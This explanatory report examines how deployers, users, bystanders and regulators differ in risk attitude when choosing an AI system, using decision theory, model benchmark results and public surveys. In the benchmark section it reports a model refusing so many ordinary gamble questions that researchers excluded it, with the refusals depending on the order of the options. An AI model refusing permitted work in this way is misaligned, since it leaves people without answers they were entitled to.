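# Whose Risk Attitude Should Determine Which AI System Is Deployed

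## What is a risk attitude, and when does it decide between two AI systems?

A risk attitude is the weight that a person or organisation gives to the bad possible outcomes of a choice relative to the good ones. Two people can agree on how good or bad each outcome would be and how likely it is, and still choose differently because one gives more weight to the bad outcomes. Economists and philosophers have mostly studied this with gambles for money and medical decisions, but it applies just as well to the choice of an AI system. Whoever deploys a system chooses a distribution of outcomes, with a lot of ordinary days, some failures, and perhaps a small chance of a failure much worse than the rest. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) models this distribution as a lottery.

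At least four parties have a stake in that choice. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system into use, such as a hospital, an employer, a taxi operator or a government agency. The end user operates the system or receives its service. A bystander neither chose the system nor uses it, but can still be hurt by it, as a pedestrian can be by a robotaxi. The regulator oversees the deployment. These four can look at the same figures and want different systems. In the model of *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, each stakeholder has a personal threshold and answers only yes or no to a proposed deployment, much as in real approval processes. Stakeholders who disagree about risk may therefore simply refuse a deployment, without saying, or perhaps knowing, that risk is the reason.

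Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, examine the related question of what risk attitude an AI agent should have when it acts for someone, and whether it should copy that person's own. This report is about the earlier choice of which system to deploy, which can depend on whose risk attitude the decision-maker applies.

### A steady system and an uneven one

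Suppose a deployer must choose between two AI systems that do the same job at the same price and with the same benefits. The steady system causes 2 serious harms every year. The uneven system causes none in nine years out of ten and 18 in the tenth. The bad year doesn't arrive on a schedule: each year has a one-in-ten chance of being bad, and nobody can tell in advance. Every harm is as bad as every other. (The example is invented, and the numbers are there to make the arithmetic easy.)

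The expected value of an option is its average outcome, calculated by multiplying each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. For the uneven system that is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 harms a year, against 2 for the steady one. A risk-neutral chooser takes the option with the best average, however widely the outcomes vary, and so chooses the uneven system. This prevents one serious harm every five years, on average. A risk-averse chooser will accept a worse average to reduce the chance of a very bad outcome, and may think one extra harm every five years is worth accepting to avoid ever having an 18-harm year.

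We can measure the strength of someone's risk aversion using the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that they find exactly as good as a given gamble. For a risk-neutral chooser, the uneven system is exactly as bad as 1.8 certain harms a year. A more cautious chooser might find it as bad as 3. Risk aversion changes the choice only if it raises this number above 2. Economists call the gap between the average and the certainty equivalent a risk premium, and *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that current AI models differ in the risk premium they show.

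Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define a stricter notion, catastrophe aversion, as a preference for the less spread-out distribution of deaths when the expected number stays the same. They note that surveys more often find the opposite preference. Choosing the steady system takes a bit more than catastrophe aversion, because the cautious chooser must also accept a slightly worse average.

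### Putting a number on caution

The decision rule that philosophers now discuss most for this purpose is risk-weighted expected utility. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, sets it out with three ingredients: utilities (numbers for how good each outcome is to the chooser), probabilities, and a risk function, written r. The calculation starts from the worst outcome, since the chooser will get at least that. It then climbs through the better outcomes one step at a time. Ordinary expected utility multiplies each improvement by the probability of getting at least that far. Buchak's rule multiplies it by r of that probability:

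value = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

Here u₁ is the utility of the worst outcome, u₂ is the utility of the next worst, and p₂ is the probability of doing at least as well as u₂. The function r goes from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never decreases. If r(p) = p, the rule is the same as expected utility and the chooser is risk-neutral.

Buchak's example is a choice between two jobs. A start-up offers utility 1, 4, 6 or 7 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5, 0.29 and 0.01, and a dull but stable job offers 4 for sure. The start-up's average utility is slightly higher, at 4.01. With r(p) = p², which reduces the weight of any benefit that isn't guaranteed, the start-up's value drops to 3.10 and the stable job is better. With r(p) = √p, which increases those weights, the start-up's value rises to 4.88 and it is the better choice.

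We can score the two AI systems the same way, counting each harm as −1. The uneven system's worst outcome is −18, and it has a 0.9 chance of doing 18 better. With r(p) = p², the 0.9 becomes 0.81, so the system scores −18 + 0.81 × 18 = −3.42. The steady system is certain to cause two harms, so it scores −2, which flips the choice in its favor.

In this example, squaring the probability amounts to drawing two of the uneven system's possible years at random and judging the system by the worse one. The chance that at least one of the two is a bad year is 19%, and 19% of 18 is 3.42. More generally, with r(p) = p to the power k, the results are as follows.

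| Risk function | Weight on the bad year | Certainty equivalent of the uneven system | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| √p | 5% | 0.92 harms a year | uneven |
| p (risk-neutral) | 10% | 1.80 | uneven |
| p to the power 1.12 | 11% | 2.00 | about equal |
| p² | 19% | 3.42 | steady |
| p³ | 27% | 4.88 | steady |

The choice flips once k exceeds about 1.12, which is a very mild risk aversion. The chooser only has to give the bad year a little more than 11% of the weight in the decision, when its probability is 10%. As k grows without limit, the score falls towards −18, and in the limit the chooser considers only the worst case.

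### Caution about risk, or about the eighteenth harm?

Expected utility theory, the orthodox account of rational choice, represents caution through utilities rather than a separate risk function. On this account, people turn down fair bets on money because of diminishing marginal utility, meaning each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before. Similarly, each further harm in a year is worse than the last. Even a slight increase of this kind is enough to change the choice. If the badness of a year with h harms is h raised to some power, the steady system is the better choice once that power exceeds about 1.05.

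The same choice can have two explanations that an observer may be unable to tell apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) separates them with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for sure to a coin flip between none and two. The first can't tolerate more than one cup, so another is worth nothing. The second would enjoy another cup just as much, but won't risk a guaranteed cup without a much larger possible gain. A hospital that can cope with 2 emergencies in a year but would be overwhelmed by 18 is like the first drinker, because the later harms really are worse. A hospital that considers the eighteenth harm exactly as bad as the first, and still refuses the uneven system, is like the second drinker.

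Two results suggest that utilities alone can't fully explain attitudes to risk. Rabin's calibration theorem, from 2000, shows that an expected-utility maximiser who turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. A utility curve bent enough to explain modest caution over small stakes therefore implies absurd caution over large ones.

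The Allais paradox, from 1953, is an older and harder problem for the orthodox theory. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No assignment of utilities to the three sums fits both preferences, because the second choice differs from the first only in replacing an 89% chance of nothing with an 89% chance of $1 million in both options. A suitable risk function can fit both preferences. Defenders of the orthodox theory can reply that missing out on a certain million brings regret, which should count as part of the outcome. This saves the theory, but if any feature can count as part of the outcome, it's hard to see which choices the theory would still rule out.

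### Can more than one risk attitude be rational?

Thoma (2022), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, describes a patient with a life-threatening condition who values every remaining year of life equally. One treatment is certain to shorten the patient's life by 2 years. The other has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise doesn't shorten it at all. These treatments correspond to the steady and uneven systems, with life-years in place of harms. The second treatment loses fewer years on average, yet it would be odd to call a patient irrational for choosing either one. A growing number of decision theorists accept that intuition and hold that rationality permits a range of risk attitudes.

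Their opponents think that the intuition misleads. One of their arguments is the money pump, which Gustafsson (2022) examines at length in *Money-Pump Arguments*. It describes a situation in which an otherwise rational person with the suspect preferences pays for something they could have kept for free, although they knew from the start which choices they would face. Buchak replies that none of the arguments that expected utility is the only rational rule succeeds. Other critics accept rational risk aversion but want a different formula. Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in *Rational risk-aversion*, attach the extra weight to the size of the outcome, so that a chooser can be nearly neutral about small bets and very cautious about large ones.

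Nobody has settled this dispute, but it matters less here than one might expect. Expected utility theory implies that a cautious deployer is mistaken to choose the steady system only if we also assume that utility measures nothing but how much the chooser values each outcome, so that equal harms must count equally. Thoma points out that the theory can allow for different risk attitudes if we drop that assumption, because the curve of the utility function can then reflect an attitude to risk as well.

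### Three differences that only look like risk attitudes

A deployer who insists on the steady system may believe that the bad year is more likely than the vendor claims, rather than being risk-averse. The two systems have equal expected harm when the probability of a bad year is one in nine. A risk-neutral engineer who puts it at 12% expects 2.16 harms a year from the uneven system and rejects it. A slightly risk-averse colleague who accepts the vendor's 10% could make the same choice, so this choice alone can't show which of them is risk-averse. More test data supporting the 10% estimate should change the engineer's mind, but not the colleague's, because the colleague already accepts that estimate.

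Two people can make the same choice, one because of her attitude to risk and the other because of his values. Clatterbuck and her co-authors imagine three diners. Nate and Kate both think Restaurant A is more than twice as good as Restaurant B, and both put the chance of getting a table at A at 50%. Nate tries for A, while Kate books B to avoid the risk. Tate also books B, but only because he dislikes the food at A; he doesn't mind risk at all.

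With AI systems, the value most likely to be confused with a risk attitude is a view about harms that happen all at once. The Kaprun train accident killed 155 people, and Austria observed two days of national mourning. In 2010, 552 people died on Austrian roads, which few would call a catastrophe. In *Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson uses this contrast to ask whether deaths that happen together are worse than the same number of deaths apart. Someone who thinks so has a reason to avoid the uneven system even if they are risk-neutral, because they consider one year with 18 harms worse than 18 years with one harm each.

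The parties may also bear different shares of the harm, which is probably the easiest difference to miss. In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo (2025) consider a hospital deciding whether to use AI to help its radiologists find cancer. In their illustrative numbers, the AI improves both detection and the avoidance of false alarms, raising the expected utility of the diagnoses from 0.18 to 0.40. They then include the effects on the hospital when someone discovers that the AI changed the outcome. If the AI causes a missed cancer, there is an 80% chance that a review will reveal it, bringing the hospital serious blame and lawsuits, while there is only a 1% chance that anyone will notice when a cancer is caught because of the AI. With these effects included, the hospital's expected utility falls to about 0.15, which is lower than the 0.18 without AI.

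So the hospital maximises its expected utility by turning down a system that would help its patients, without giving any bad outcome more weight than its probability warrants. The same can happen with the steady and uneven systems. If people trace only half of the steady system's scattered harms back to it, but all of the harms in an 18-harm year, a deployer who cares only about traced harms expects 1.0 a year from the steady system and 1.8 from the uneven one. Choosing the steady system will look cautious, but the deployer is only minimising the traced harms it expects.

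Real cases are harder to classify. Lehner and Yeo also discuss the robotaxi company Cruise, whose cars in San Francisco had 94% fewer at-fault accidents than human-driven ride-hail cars, according to a September 2023 report. About a week later, a human driver hit a pedestrian and pushed them into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged them about 20 feet while pulling over. California withdrew the company's licence, though the accident did not overturn the statistics. Lehner and Yeo attribute the withdrawal to the public reaction that the regulator and Cruise's owner, GM, had to face. But a regulator might have made the same decision because it was risk-averse, and the decision alone doesn't show which reason applied.

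### When the attitude makes no difference

Sometimes every reasonable risk attitude picks the same system. If an engineer improved the uneven system so that its bad year brought 2 harms instead of 18, it would never do worse than the steady one and would usually do better. The general condition is called stochastic dominance. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) defines one option as dominating another if, for every level of outcome, it has at least as great a chance of doing at least that well. The dominating option can still do worse in some years. For example, a system that causes 1 harm in even years and 3 in odd years dominates one that causes 4 in even years and 1 in odd years. Every chooser who follows Buchak's rule with a strictly rising risk function respects dominance.

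Even when neither system dominates, their average harms may be too far apart for risk attitude to change the choice. If the steady system caused 4 harms a year, even the chooser with r(p) = p² would take the uneven one, since 4 is worse than 3.42. That chooser and the risk-neutral one disagree only when the steady system causes between 1.8 and 3.42 harms a year.

Repetition narrows the disagreement further. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people, when considering a long series of decisions as a whole, would prefer to take the option with the best average every time, and that this preference should guide each single choice. The example supports the first claim when the series is long enough. Over ten years, the uneven system has a 35% chance of causing no harm and a 26% chance of causing 36 harms or more, while the steady system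 is certain to cause 20. A chooser who applies r(p) = p² to the ten-year total still prefers the steady system. If the chooser applies the same function to the total over more than about 230 independent years, or 230 independent sites in a single year, the preference reverses because good and bad results largely cancel out.

That argument depends on the sites being independent. Copies of one AI system tend to share flaws, and if a single flaw gives all 230 sites a bad year at the same time, good years at some sites can't offset bad years at others. Under Rheinberger and Treich's definition, one gamble multiplied by N is more catastrophic than N separate gambles with the same average. Whether a deployer can appeal to the long run therefore depends on how correlated the system's failures are across sites, which the yearly average for one site doesn't reveal.

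Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Someone who cares about the total amount of good or harm in the world faces a great deal of uncertainty unrelated to the choice they are making. Under certain conditions, enough of this background uncertainty can make the option with the better average dominate the other, and then risk attitude no longer affects the choice. A regulator that looks at every accident in a country faces far more background uncertainty than a hospital that looks at its own record, so whether to deploy the uneven system could depend on risk attitude for the hospital but hardly at all for the regulator.

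## How much do AI systems differ in the risks they take?

The steady and uneven systems are imaginary, but AI systems already in use differ in similar ways. One language model may take a gamble that another turns down for a safe option. When neither can answer a question, one may guess while the other replies "I don't know." A deployer who picks a model for its price or coding scores also gets the way it handles risk. Many systems also have a setting for how confident they must be before they act, and whoever chooses that setting chooses a risk attitude, even if they consider it a technical detail.

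### Coin flips against sure amounts

The most detailed measurements come from *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, which researchers at Rethink Priorities released in November 2026. They tested nine models from eight developers. In the basic test, a model chose between a sure number of tokens (an imaginary currency) and a 50% chance of 20 tokens, with nothing otherwise. The researchers varied the sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens and posed each choice 50 times. They took a model's certainty equivalent to be the sure amount it would choose half the time.

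A lower score means more caution. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, but a risk-neutral model scores about 9.5 because the sure amounts go up in whole tokens. It gambles when the sure amount is 9 and takes the sure amount when it is 10, so its score is halfway between the two.

The researchers also ran this test on fifteen OpenAI models from five generations. Among the full-size models, GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57, GPT-5.1 had 9.29 and GPT-5.6 had 9.49, the closest to neutral that the test can measure. The smaller models moved toward neutrality less steadily. The smallest size fell from 8.97 in the GPT-4 generation to 7.06 at GPT-5.4, but by GPT-5.6 every size was within half a token of neutrality.

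Researchers asked two AI models to classify the explanations that older and newer models from seven other families gave for their choices. According to these explanations, most of the older models worked out the expected value correctly but then chose against it because of some detail of the scenario. Newer models more often considered only the numbers. Among GPT answers that followed the expected value, the share that ignored the scenario entirely rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. The researchers acknowledge that a model's explanation may not give the real reason for its choice, but the choices themselves shifted in the same direction in six of the seven families.

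This risk neutrality is rather crude, because the models treat the number of dollars or bus trips as if it were the value of having them. That leaves out diminishing marginal utility, which can make caution sensible.

Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of thirteen realistic scenarios. In one, it managed a teachers' pension fund and had to choose between a sure return and a gamble with equal chances of a high or low return. It calculated that the gamble had the higher average return but chose the sure one. Its stated reason was that the retirees couldn't absorb a shortfall. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also cautious with the pension fund, but in almost none of the other scenarios.

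Opus 5 is harder to predict, however. Its certainty equivalent moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw all the sure amounts together or one at a time, a change that made no difference to the other three models in that comparison. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but its stability figures are spreads, so Opus 5's larger numbers mean that it is less stable.)

Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused so many of the questions that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. They describe this as extreme risk aversion, which seems doubtful because refusals caused by risk should not depend on the order of the options. In a scenario about the model's autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first in the prompt and 1% of the time when the sure option came first.

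### Who benefits, and how much is at stake

A model's measured risk attitude depends on the choice it faces, so a deployer can't summarize it with a single number. In another set of token gambles, the researchers varied who would receive the winnings. When the recipient was a human, they asked the model to estimate what that person would prefer.

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
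|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

The first five models in the table are all most cautious when choosing for a human, although Llama only moves from mildly risk-seeking to risk-neutral. The other four, including GPT-5.6 Sol, show no meaningful shift, even though a model that really estimated a stranger's preferences should become more cautious, since most people are somewhat risk-averse.

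Models also become more cautious as the stakes grow. As the average value of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, Claude Sonnet 5's risk premium rose from 10% to 24% of that value, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from zero to about 8%. A company that tests a model on small sums before trusting it with large ones could therefore find it more cautious in use than it was in testing.

All of these gambles had even odds, which seriously limits what they show about the choice between the steady and uneven systems, where the bad year has a one-in-ten chance. Suppose a model follows Buchak's rule, values every token equally and has a risk function of the form p to the power k. It will then choose the steady system if k is above 1.12. GPT-4.1's score of 7.57 implies a k of about 1.4, so it would choose the steady system. A model that switches somewhere between 9 and 10 tokens could have any k from 1 to about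 1.15, so it could look perfectly neutral in this test and still choose the steady system. Real risk functions also needn't have this shape, since someone can be relaxed about coin flips and very worried about rare disasters.

It's also unclear whether choices between lotteries predict what a model does when it writes code or handles a customer's account. The Rethink Priorities researchers leave that question to future work and cite evidence that models' stated preferences don't correlate strongly with their behaviour as agents.

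### How often models guess

Answering a question is also a gamble if a wrong answer is worse than none. The independent evaluation firm Artificial Analysis tests models with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a set of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The firm calculates how often a model gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none, on the questions it didn't get right. It calls this the hallucination rate, though "guessing rate" describes it better.

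The differences are much larger than in the coin flips. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The following month, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%.

Whether a guess is worth making depends on the penalty for being wrong. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and no answer scores 0. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. This is positive only when p is above λ/(1 + λ), so guessing is worthwhile at any confidence with no penalty, above 50% with a penalty of 1, and above 90% with a penalty of 9. We can also choose the threshold first and derive the scores from it. *Can Language Models Learn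 When to Abstain?* (2026) does this for a threshold of 85%, where a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85.

The penalty for wrong answers can decide which model looks better. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that, on an earlier version of the test, Argon got 50% of the questions right with a guessing rate of 15%, while GPT-6 Astra got 63% right with a guessing rate of 51%. Argon therefore gave about 7.5 wrong answers per hundred questions, and Astra gave about 19. The two models nearly tied on the firm's net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and so applies a penalty of 1. The other rows below show the same answers scored with different penalties.

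| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 50 | 63 |
| 1 (published scores) | 50% | 42 | 43 |
| 3 | 75% | about 28 | about 6 |
| 9 | 90% | about −18 | about −107 |

A buyer who judges by accuracy alone will choose the bolder model, but one who thinks a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good should choose the more cautious one. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, both models do worse than a system that never answers.

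The right penalty also depends on what happens when the system doesn't answer. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) sets the acceptable error rate at the cost of not answering divided by the cost of an error. If passing a question to a member of staff costs $5 and a wrong answer costs $100, the system should answer only when its chance of error is below 5%. If nobody is available and not answering costs $30, the acceptable chance of error rises to 30%.

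### Willing to guess, or too sure of itself?

A high guessing rate doesn't prove that a model is willing to take risks, because the model may overestimate its chance of being right. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, for example if it is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Suppose two models each have a 30% chance of being right, and the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. One estimates its chance at 70% and answers, which would be sensible if the estimate were correct. The other correctly estimates 30% and answers anyway. Their guessing rates are the same, but the first needs better calibration and the second needs a different rule for when to answer.

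*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) separates poor calibration from failure to act on confidence by raising the prompt's stated penalty for wrong answers and recording both the model's stated confidence and whether it answered. Confidence stayed level, as it should, since the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is correct. But the models also kept answering when the penalty far outweighed the possible reward. Poor calibration can't explain that, because even an overconfident model should decline to answer more often as the penalty rises.

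Systems that take more risks in the coin flips don't seem to guess more on factual questions, either. GPT-5.6 Sol, which looked almost exactly risk-neutral in the coin flips, had a guessing rate of 92% when Artificial Analysis (2026) compared it with its successor in September. Claude Opus 5.5 refused many of the coin flips but guesses about half the time on factual questions. A deployer who wants a cautious system has to test for caution in the task the system will do.

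### What an alarm threshold implies

With a diagnostic classifier, the risk attitude can be a single number, t, that someone chooses. The classifier estimates the probability that a patient has a disease and raises an alarm if that probability is at least t. Lowering t catches more cases but causes more false alarms.

Call the harm of a missed case M and the harm of a false alarm F, each compared with making the right decision for that patient. For a patient whose probability of disease is exactly t, raising the alarm has an expected harm of (1 − t)F, because the patient is healthy with probability 1 − t. Staying silent has an expected harm of tM. If t is the right threshold, these must be equal, so:

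M/F = (1 − t)/t

A hospital that acts at a threshold of 10% is treating a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm (0.9/0.1). At 5% the ratio is 19 to 1, and at 50% the two errors count equally. *UtilityBench* (2026) argues more generally that nobody can use confidence to make decisions without specifying how bad each possible outcome would be. A hospital that keeps the manufacturer's default threshold has accepted somebody's weighting of the two errors, even if it has never seen that weighting written down.

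The 9 to 1 ratio mixes values with caution, though, so we can't infer from it how cautious the hospital is. The formula assumes a risk-neutral chooser who thinks a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose the chooser instead uses Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², and counts both kinds of correct decision as zero harm. At a threshold of 10%, raising the alarm then scores −0.99F and staying silent scores −0.19M, where F is the harm of a false alarm and M is the harm of a missed case. These scores are equal when a missed case is about 5.2 times as bad as a false alarm, so a cautious hospital with that milder view of the harm would set the same 10% threshold as a risk-neutral hospital with a 9 to 1 view.

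The formula also needs calibrated probabilities. If only 5% of the patients to whom the classifier gives a 10% risk have the disease, the hospital is acting on a ratio of 19 to 1 while believing it chose 9 to 1.

### Can prompts or training change a model's risk behaviour?

A threshold is easy to adjust, as is the driving style in some cars. The obvious equivalent for a language model is an instruction in the prompt, but this has worked badly for controlling how readily models guess. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found that leading models almost ignored penalties for wrong answers when the prompt stated them, consistent with the later experiment on stated confidence. Both tests predate the current models, which may respond better.

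Describing a concrete consequence may make models cautious more reliably than naming a penalty. In some scenarios in the Rethink Priorities tests, the bad outcome included a definite event, such as a bridge closing or the authorities seizing a bank. Models that were cautious in these scenarios stayed cautious however the researchers reworded the prompt. When the bad outcome was just a lower number, such as fewer trips, small changes in wording affected the models' choices much more.

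Training has stronger effects, some of them unintended. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, gave 50 models several standard tests of risk-taking. One was a bet with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times as much. It gains about 15 cents per dollar on average, so a risk-neutral model should stake everything. Some models did, and others staked little or nothing. The researchers then trained five models further to be harmless, helpful and honest, and found that a 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2 to 8%. The added caution persisted even when the researchers prompted the models to be risk-loving.

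That result is hard to reconcile with the drift towards risk neutrality in newer models, whose developers also train them to be helpful and harmless. The five models included GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, and later training may have changed the relationship. Either way, an update meant to improve a model's manners or reasoning can change the risks it takes, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that this can happen without notice to the firms that rely on the model.

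Developers can also change risk behaviour on purpose. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) pushed models from six families towards and away from traits such as risk aversion and answering beyond their knowledge. They measured the shift, and their measurements from one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others. They also illustrate why more caution isn't always better, using a choice between a sure $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest average payoff, $15, and a model can miss it by being too cautious or too reckless.

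*Honesty over Accuracy* offers the most direct method. During training, developers score the model's answers by the rule set out above and choose the penalty for wrong answers. On logic puzzles, mathematics and medical questions, different penalties produced models suited to different levels of risk. A single model that adjusted to whatever penalty the user requested would be more convenient, but the paper reports that models trained for one fixed penalty did better. With this method, a deployer therefore gets the best results by settling on a penalty before choosing the model.

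## How far do deployers, users, bystanders and experts differ in the risk they accept?

Anyone who chooses an AI system for other people needs some idea of how much risk those people would accept. In surveys about AI, drivers, patients, doctors and the general public often give very different answers, but that doesn't yet show that their risk attitudes differ. To show that, a researcher would have to offer everyone two systems with similar average outcomes, make sure they all agree on the probabilities, and vary only how bad the bad outcomes are.

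Hardly any survey separates people's attitudes to risk from their other reasons for rejecting an AI system. Most describe a system with a single figure for its average safety or accuracy. People who turn the system down may doubt that figure, care about something it leaves out, or expect to bear more of the harm than others do.

### How safe must a self-driving car be?

In December 2024 DG Cities, a British consultancy, asked a representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK whether they would use a self-driving car at four levels of safety. Suraci reports in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* that only 3.7% would use a car slightly less safe than a competent and careful human driver, the benchmark in UK law. The share rose to 36.8% for a car as safe as such a driver, 56.5% for a slightly safer car, and about three in four for a much safer one.

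Almost nobody, then, would trade a little safety for the convenience of not driving. Nearly two-thirds would not use a car exactly as safe as a careful human. Risk aversion explains this poorly, because nothing in the question suggested that the car's accidents would be worse or more clustered than a human driver's. Respondents may have doubted that the car would be that safe or believed that they drive better than a careful human, and some people like driving.

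Most respondents also underestimated how dangerous the roads are now. Traffic killed or seriously injured 29,711 people in the UK in 2023, but 92% guessed too low, and the average guess was 11,402. Suraci suggests that people who underestimate this danger see less reason to want safer cars. Their underestimate is a mistaken belief rather than an attitude to risk, and it can't explain why people reject a car that is as safe as a careful human.

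DG Cities ran another survey in February 2025 about support for self-driving cars on UK roads in general. Support was almost twice as high for cars that would cut deaths and serious injuries by 10% as for cars that would leave them unchanged. On the 2023 figures, 10% is about 3,000 people a year.

Earlier research, done before self-driving cars were widely used, seemed to show that people demanded much more safety from them. In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent surveyed about 1,050 people in China and South Korea. Each participant rated the acceptability of a series of accident rates, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. About half rated them as the risks of human-driven cars and the rest as the risks of self-driving cars. The death rate that a given share of each group would accept was 4.7 times as high for human-driven cars as for self-driving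 cars in China, and 5.5 times as high in South Korea. Liu and colleagues concluded that people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones.

By the same measure, human drivers are also far too dangerous. Half of the Korean participants would accept a rate of one death per 100,000 people a year from human-driven cars, but the real rate was 8.5. In China, the real rate was about 90 times what half of the participants would accept. Since people in both countries still drive, these ratings are a poor guide to which risks they would refuse in practice.

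To explain the stricter demand, the researchers asked 292 students at a Chinese university to imagine a taxi ride with either a human driver or a self-driving car, each with the safety record of the average human driver. Students who imagined the self-driving car were less willing to accept the risk. Lower trust in its driving, rather than fear or dread, accounted for the difference. If the students trusted the car less because they didn't believe its stated record, they differed in how likely they thought a crash was rather than in their attitude to risk.

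In the UK survey, most people said they would use a car only slightly safer than a careful driver, which suggests that "four to five times as safe" isn't a fixed requirement. The surveys differ too much in country and questions to show that people have become more accepting.

### The car people approve of and the car they would buy

The same person may want different things from a self-driving car as a passenger and as a pedestrian. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan asked Americans about emergencies in which the car can't save everyone. In one survey, 76% thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants wanted other people to buy cars that would do this, but preferred for themselves a car that would always protect its passengers. The median likelihood of buying a self-driving car fell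 from 59 to 21, on a scale from 0 to 100, if the law required cars to make the sacrifice.

This gap can appear without any change in risk attitude, because the buyer sits inside the car and bears more of the harm from the sacrifice, while a person judging what is moral considers everyone on the road.

Later studies have found a less uniform pattern. Nazari and Noruzoliaee (2025), in *Planning and Policy for Safer Roads with Autonomous Vehicles*, surveyed 176 people in San Francisco and 159 in San Antonio, then used a statistical model to estimate how different rules for unavoidable crashes would affect their willingness to ride. San Franciscans were initially more willing to ride, but rules that put pedestrians first made them noticeably less willing. Willingness in San Antonio was more stable and rose modestly, particularly under rules that favoured passengers. The paper also describes a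 2023 survey by Sui of 460 people in China, who rejected purely self-protective cars and purely utilitarian ones about equally often and preferred a compromise.

A taxi operator's customer survey therefore measures what people want as passengers. Many of those customers are also pedestrians, and they could answer quite differently in that role.

### Patients often want AI, with a doctor involved

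Patients generally view medical AI favourably. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. About 58% had a positive view of AI in medicine and 10% a negative one. Asked who should make a diagnosis, 73% wanted doctors and AI to work together, with the doctor making the final decision. Only 7% wanted doctors to work alone, and 4% wanted AI to. The sample wasn't random, since patients chose whether to fill in a form at the hospital, and people who dislike AI may have been more or less likely to do so.

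One question comes close to measuring risk aversion. Patients chose between a highly accurate AI whose reasoning they could follow and an even more accurate one whose reasoning they could not. About 70% chose the first, giving up some average performance. They may have wanted protection against strange failures, which a doctor is more likely to catch if the reasoning is visible. But they may equally have thought that patients are entitled to an explanation, which has nothing to do with risk.

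Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much a doctor's presence matters compared with other features. They asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a rash that an AI would diagnose from a photograph. Each person chose between two possible visits, six times. The visits varied randomly in the AI's performance, its training data, who had approved it, and whether a clinician was present.

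A clinician's presence made people 18 percentage points more likely to choose a visit. Approval by the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator of medical devices, added 11 points, as did certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known hospital group. Certification by the local hospital added 8. Compared with an AI that performs worse than a general practitioner, one that matches a general practitioner added 19 points, and one that outperforms a specialist added 33. Improving the AI from matching a general practitioner to outperforming a specialist therefore added about 13 points, less than a clinician's presence did.

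These figures are averages over all the other features, so they don't show why people want the clinician. A risk-averse patient might want one to protect against the AI's rare bad mistakes. If so, the clinician should matter less to that patient when the AI's worst mistakes are mild. The researchers didn't test this, because they described only the AI's typical performance and never varied how badly it could fail.

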